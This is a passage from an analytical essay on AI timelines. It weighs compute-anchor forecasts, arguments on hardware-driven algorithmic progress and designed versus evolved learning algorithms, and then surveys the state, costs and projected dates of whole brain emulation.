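Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's estimates as a rough upper limit, because by the time a very expensive route becomes affordable, someone will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. The estimates can therefore be informative even if human-level AI comes from a different method. Cotra expected her model to understate the chance of human-level AI by dates as late as 2075, because people would probably have found another path by then. Karnofsky also thought Moravec's forecast was impressive for one made decades ahead with no roadmap.

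Yudkowsky argues that this defence holds only if the expensive route would work. In 2021 he suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a human brain, would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. The evidence so far favours Karnofsky, because models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, although partly through reinforcement learning and other changes.

A stall would support Yudkowsky's view, because it would show that the anchors based on larger ordinary networks relied on a route that didn't work. The upper limit would then rest mainly on evolution, the main compute-intensive route left. Evolution did produce human-level intelligence once, but rerunning it would take so much more compute than is available that the limit would rule out very little.

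Carl Shulman attributes most past AI progress to hardware. Over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the number of researchers has grown by only a few. He argues that faster computers also lead to better algorithms, because researchers can run more experiments and methods that were once too slow become worth developing. Robin Hanson has similarly suggested that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for algorithms, but that most are hard to explore until hardware improves.

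Measurements of recent progress support this view. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the last decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. Most of the innovations tested had small benefits that did not depend on scale, and together these improved efficiency less than tenfold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports that, in tests on small language models, some techniques improved efficiency up to 3.5-fold at all the sizes tested. Others made the smallest models worse and caught up with the baseline only as the models grew, so a researcher with a small budget would have rejected them.

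If Shulman is right, a successor to deep learning might not take long, because the hardware for it may already exist. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP while growing up. That much computation cost about $1 million at 2023 prices. Researchers have only recently been able to afford many experiments on this scale, so their failure to find a method that learns like a person is weak evidence that the search will take a long time.

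However, these studies cover only improvements to neural networks that learn by SGD. Nobody has measured whether more computing power also helps people find a fundamentally different approach. Shulman's argument also implies that progress on algorithms would slow if a stall led companies to stop buying chips.

### Would people design the algorithm or evolve it?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Steven Byrnes argues that people will design the learning algorithm for human-level AI themselves, rather than leave most of the design to an evolution-like automatic search that produces a system nobody understands. In his comparison, programmers take the place of evolution, the code they write is like the human genome, training is like a lifetime of learning, and the trained model is like an adult's thinking.

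He supports this with the history of engineering. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they studied flight and tested designs instead of evolving simulated aeroplanes. People also invented all the well-known learning algorithms. He thinks this is because learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles that people can work out, and can take weeks to run, so an automatic search can't test many of them. Automatic search is better suited to programs that run quickly and are too complicated for anyone to write, such as one that recognises trucks in photographs.

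Byrnes adds that an evolved algorithm would probably run many orders of magnitude more slowly than a designed one, because it would be too opaque for programmers or their software tools to optimise. He does expect automatic searches to adjust settings within an algorithm designed by humans.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that Byrnes had ignored a good deal of research on evolving learning algorithms, including AutoML-Zero and a 2021 study by John Co-Reyes and colleagues. In that study, an evolutionary search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that Byrnes had listed among the human inventions. Gwern also thought Byrnes hadn't dealt with Sutton's bitter lesson, which favours computation over human design.

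Gwern's examples show that automatic searches can find learning algorithms, including some new ones. Co-Reyes and colleagues started their search from DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning method, and it produced new versions. But these were variations on a human design, so Byrnes could still be right that people will find the next fundamentally different method first. In-context learning is a better counterexample, because it emerged from training by SGD without anyone designing it. Byrnes acknowledged that this happened in GPT-3 but doubted that in-context learning was the right kind of learning for human-level AI. If deep learning stalls, that would suggest his doubt was correct.

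Byrnes's *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) estimates how long it would take to turn such an algorithm into human-level AI. The estimate depends on four assumptions, which he adopts for the sake of argument without fully believing them:

1. The secret of human intelligence is a learning algorithm.
2. That algorithm is fundamentally different from deep neural networks.
3. People could understand it, but nobody knows yet how it works.
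4. Someone will eventually work it out.

The second assumption fits a stall in deep learning well. The third is more doubtful, because neuroscientists have studied the brain for over a century without finding such an algorithm.

Byrnes thinks there is more than about a 25% chance that, once someone understood it, building industrial systems and training them would take less than ten years. Deep learning took seven years to get from AlexNet in 2012 to GPT-2, a language model with over a billion weights, in 2019. He guesses that a successor would take three to six years, since it could use many of the same data centres and engineers. Training might add less than five years. AlphaStar's training run performed 10²³ FLOP in 14 days, so 10²⁴ FLOP at the same speed would take 140 days.

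He expects training to cost less than $10 million, partly because a program can use the brain's methods without simulating its neurons. For example, a circuit of 30 neurons might produce a steady rhythm that one line of code for a sine wave could reproduce.

If development took five to ten years, the median wait under Lindy's law would rise from 16 years to between 21 and 26. Alexander expects a shorter delay, because he attributes most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to building up computing power that companies now have.

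### How to copy a brain

Whole brain emulation would produce human-level AI without anyone discovering how intelligence works. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from simulation in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as a brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might write convincingly in that person's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the person would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

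The first step is scanning. Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Another technique, expansion microscopy, uses an absorbent gel to swell the tissue up to 24 times in each direction, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the connections. It can also show which proteins are present, and these affect how strongly neurons influence one another.

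The second step is to reconstruct the connectome, the brain's full wiring diagram. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people fix the places where it has split one neuron into pieces or merged two together. Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that these corrections take 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take over 40 hours for a mouse neuron.

The third step is to run the wiring diagram as a program. Each simulated neuron follows equations that determine when it fires, with settings such as the strength of each connection. The wiring diagram doesn't supply all the settings, so researchers also record neural activity in living animals and adjust the model until it behaves the same way.

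### What researchers have mapped and simulated

In September 2026 an international team published the largest map of a whole brain so far. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes a map of 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. That is about half an hour per neuron. At that rate, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take over 20 million years of labour.

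The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron in the 1980s, for the first complete map (of the worm *C. elegans*), to about $100 in recent projects on small animals. Schons calculates that mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a cost of $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, but mapping a human brain at that price would still cost $86 billion.

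Most of the recent improvement comes from automating the corrections. In a 2023 report, the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that the corrections alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing system that reduces the human work of correction about 80-fold. Schons now thinks that with such tools, mapping a mouse brain could take about five years and cost $100 million. PATHFINDER was built with deep learning, but it would still be available if deep learning stalled.

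Simulations are much less advanced than maps:

| Animal | Neurons | Mapped so far | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Whole nervous system | Crawling, but no learning |
| Fruit fly | 166,700 | Whole nervous system | Responses in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | Small parts | Parts of the brain, such as a column of visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Tiny samples | Firing in a full-sized network with guessed wiring |

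The fly model, from the University of California, Berkeley, used the wiring diagram of a real fly's brain. When researchers simulated the taste of sugar, the model's neural activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But most of the simulated brain was silent, and the model couldn't fly, court or learn.

The human model is larger and much cruder. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, at 1/120 of natural speed. They guessed the wiring from a medical scan of one researcher's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth as many connections as a real one has.

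Realistic behaviour is not good evidence that an emulation works. In 2026, Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly and released a video of it walking in a virtual world. Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues connected a worm's wiring diagram to the same kind of fly body and used reinforcement learning to make it walk. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes neuroscientists who suspect that a random network might work as well. Eon's head of engineering agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy.

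### Why computing power isn't the main obstacle

Emulating a human brain needs far less computation than rerunning evolution. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) estimates that one human emulation would need up to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a year of thought. That is slightly more than GPT-4's training took. Memory is a tighter limit and raises the requirement to between 10,000 and 40,000 advanced AI chips. The world had the equivalent of about 18 million at the end of 2025.

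Researchers lack data on brain activity. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any adult animal's brain, and the best recordings of the worm cover only half of its 302 neurons. According to Schons, the largest recordings follow about a million neurons at 20 measurements per second, while a human brain would require 86 billion neurons at 200 per second, or 860,000 times as much data. Recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, and at that rate it would take 85 years to reach this level. Zanichelli and colleagues report faster growth, a hundredfold since 2008, but even at that rate it would take about 50 years. To emulate a human brain sooner, researchers would have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, and no one yet knows how to do this reliably.

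Learning is another gap, and a serious one for human-level AI. Most current brain models keep the strength of every connection fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that a human emulation with fixed connection strengths might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but could not form new memories. Researchers understand fairly well how neurons fire, but not how connections change over hours and days. They also can't watch these changes across a whole brain, because the methods that show individual connections destroy the tissue.

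Combining data from many people would make this problem worse. Schons expects the first human emulation to be a generic brain built this way, not a copy of a particular person. Such a brain might lack any adult's knowledge and so have to learn almost everything after it was switched on.

### Dates for a human emulation

Schons expects a convincing emulation of a fruit fly or young fish within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he estimates that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which extends his range to about 2100.

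The early end looks optimistic. Schons himself estimates that the first human wiring diagram would cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage, more than his budget for the whole emulation. But scanning could become much cheaper. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that electron microscopes would need about 190,000 machine-years to scan one human brain. An optimised form of expansion microscopy could reduce this to 16,000 machine-years, at a total cost of perhaps $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined the necessary techniques.

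The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (2026) also puts human brain emulation a few decades away. The article is about the report Schons led, and one of the report's authors works at the institute, so it isn't independent support for his dates.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* broadly agrees with Schons and concludes that emulation is unlikely to come before human-level AI. But this conclusion relies on AI arriving within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If deep learning stalled, there would be much more time to develop emulation first.

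A stall in deep learning might not slow brain emulation much. Schons doubts that better AI would speed up the whole process, because many steps involve handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. Money could make a larger difference. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, so even a small share of the money now going to AI would transform the field.

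Researchers might benefit from this work even without finishing a human emulation. If they discovered how the connections in a mouse's brain change as it learns, they might be able to build the kind of learning algorithm that Byrnes has in mind.
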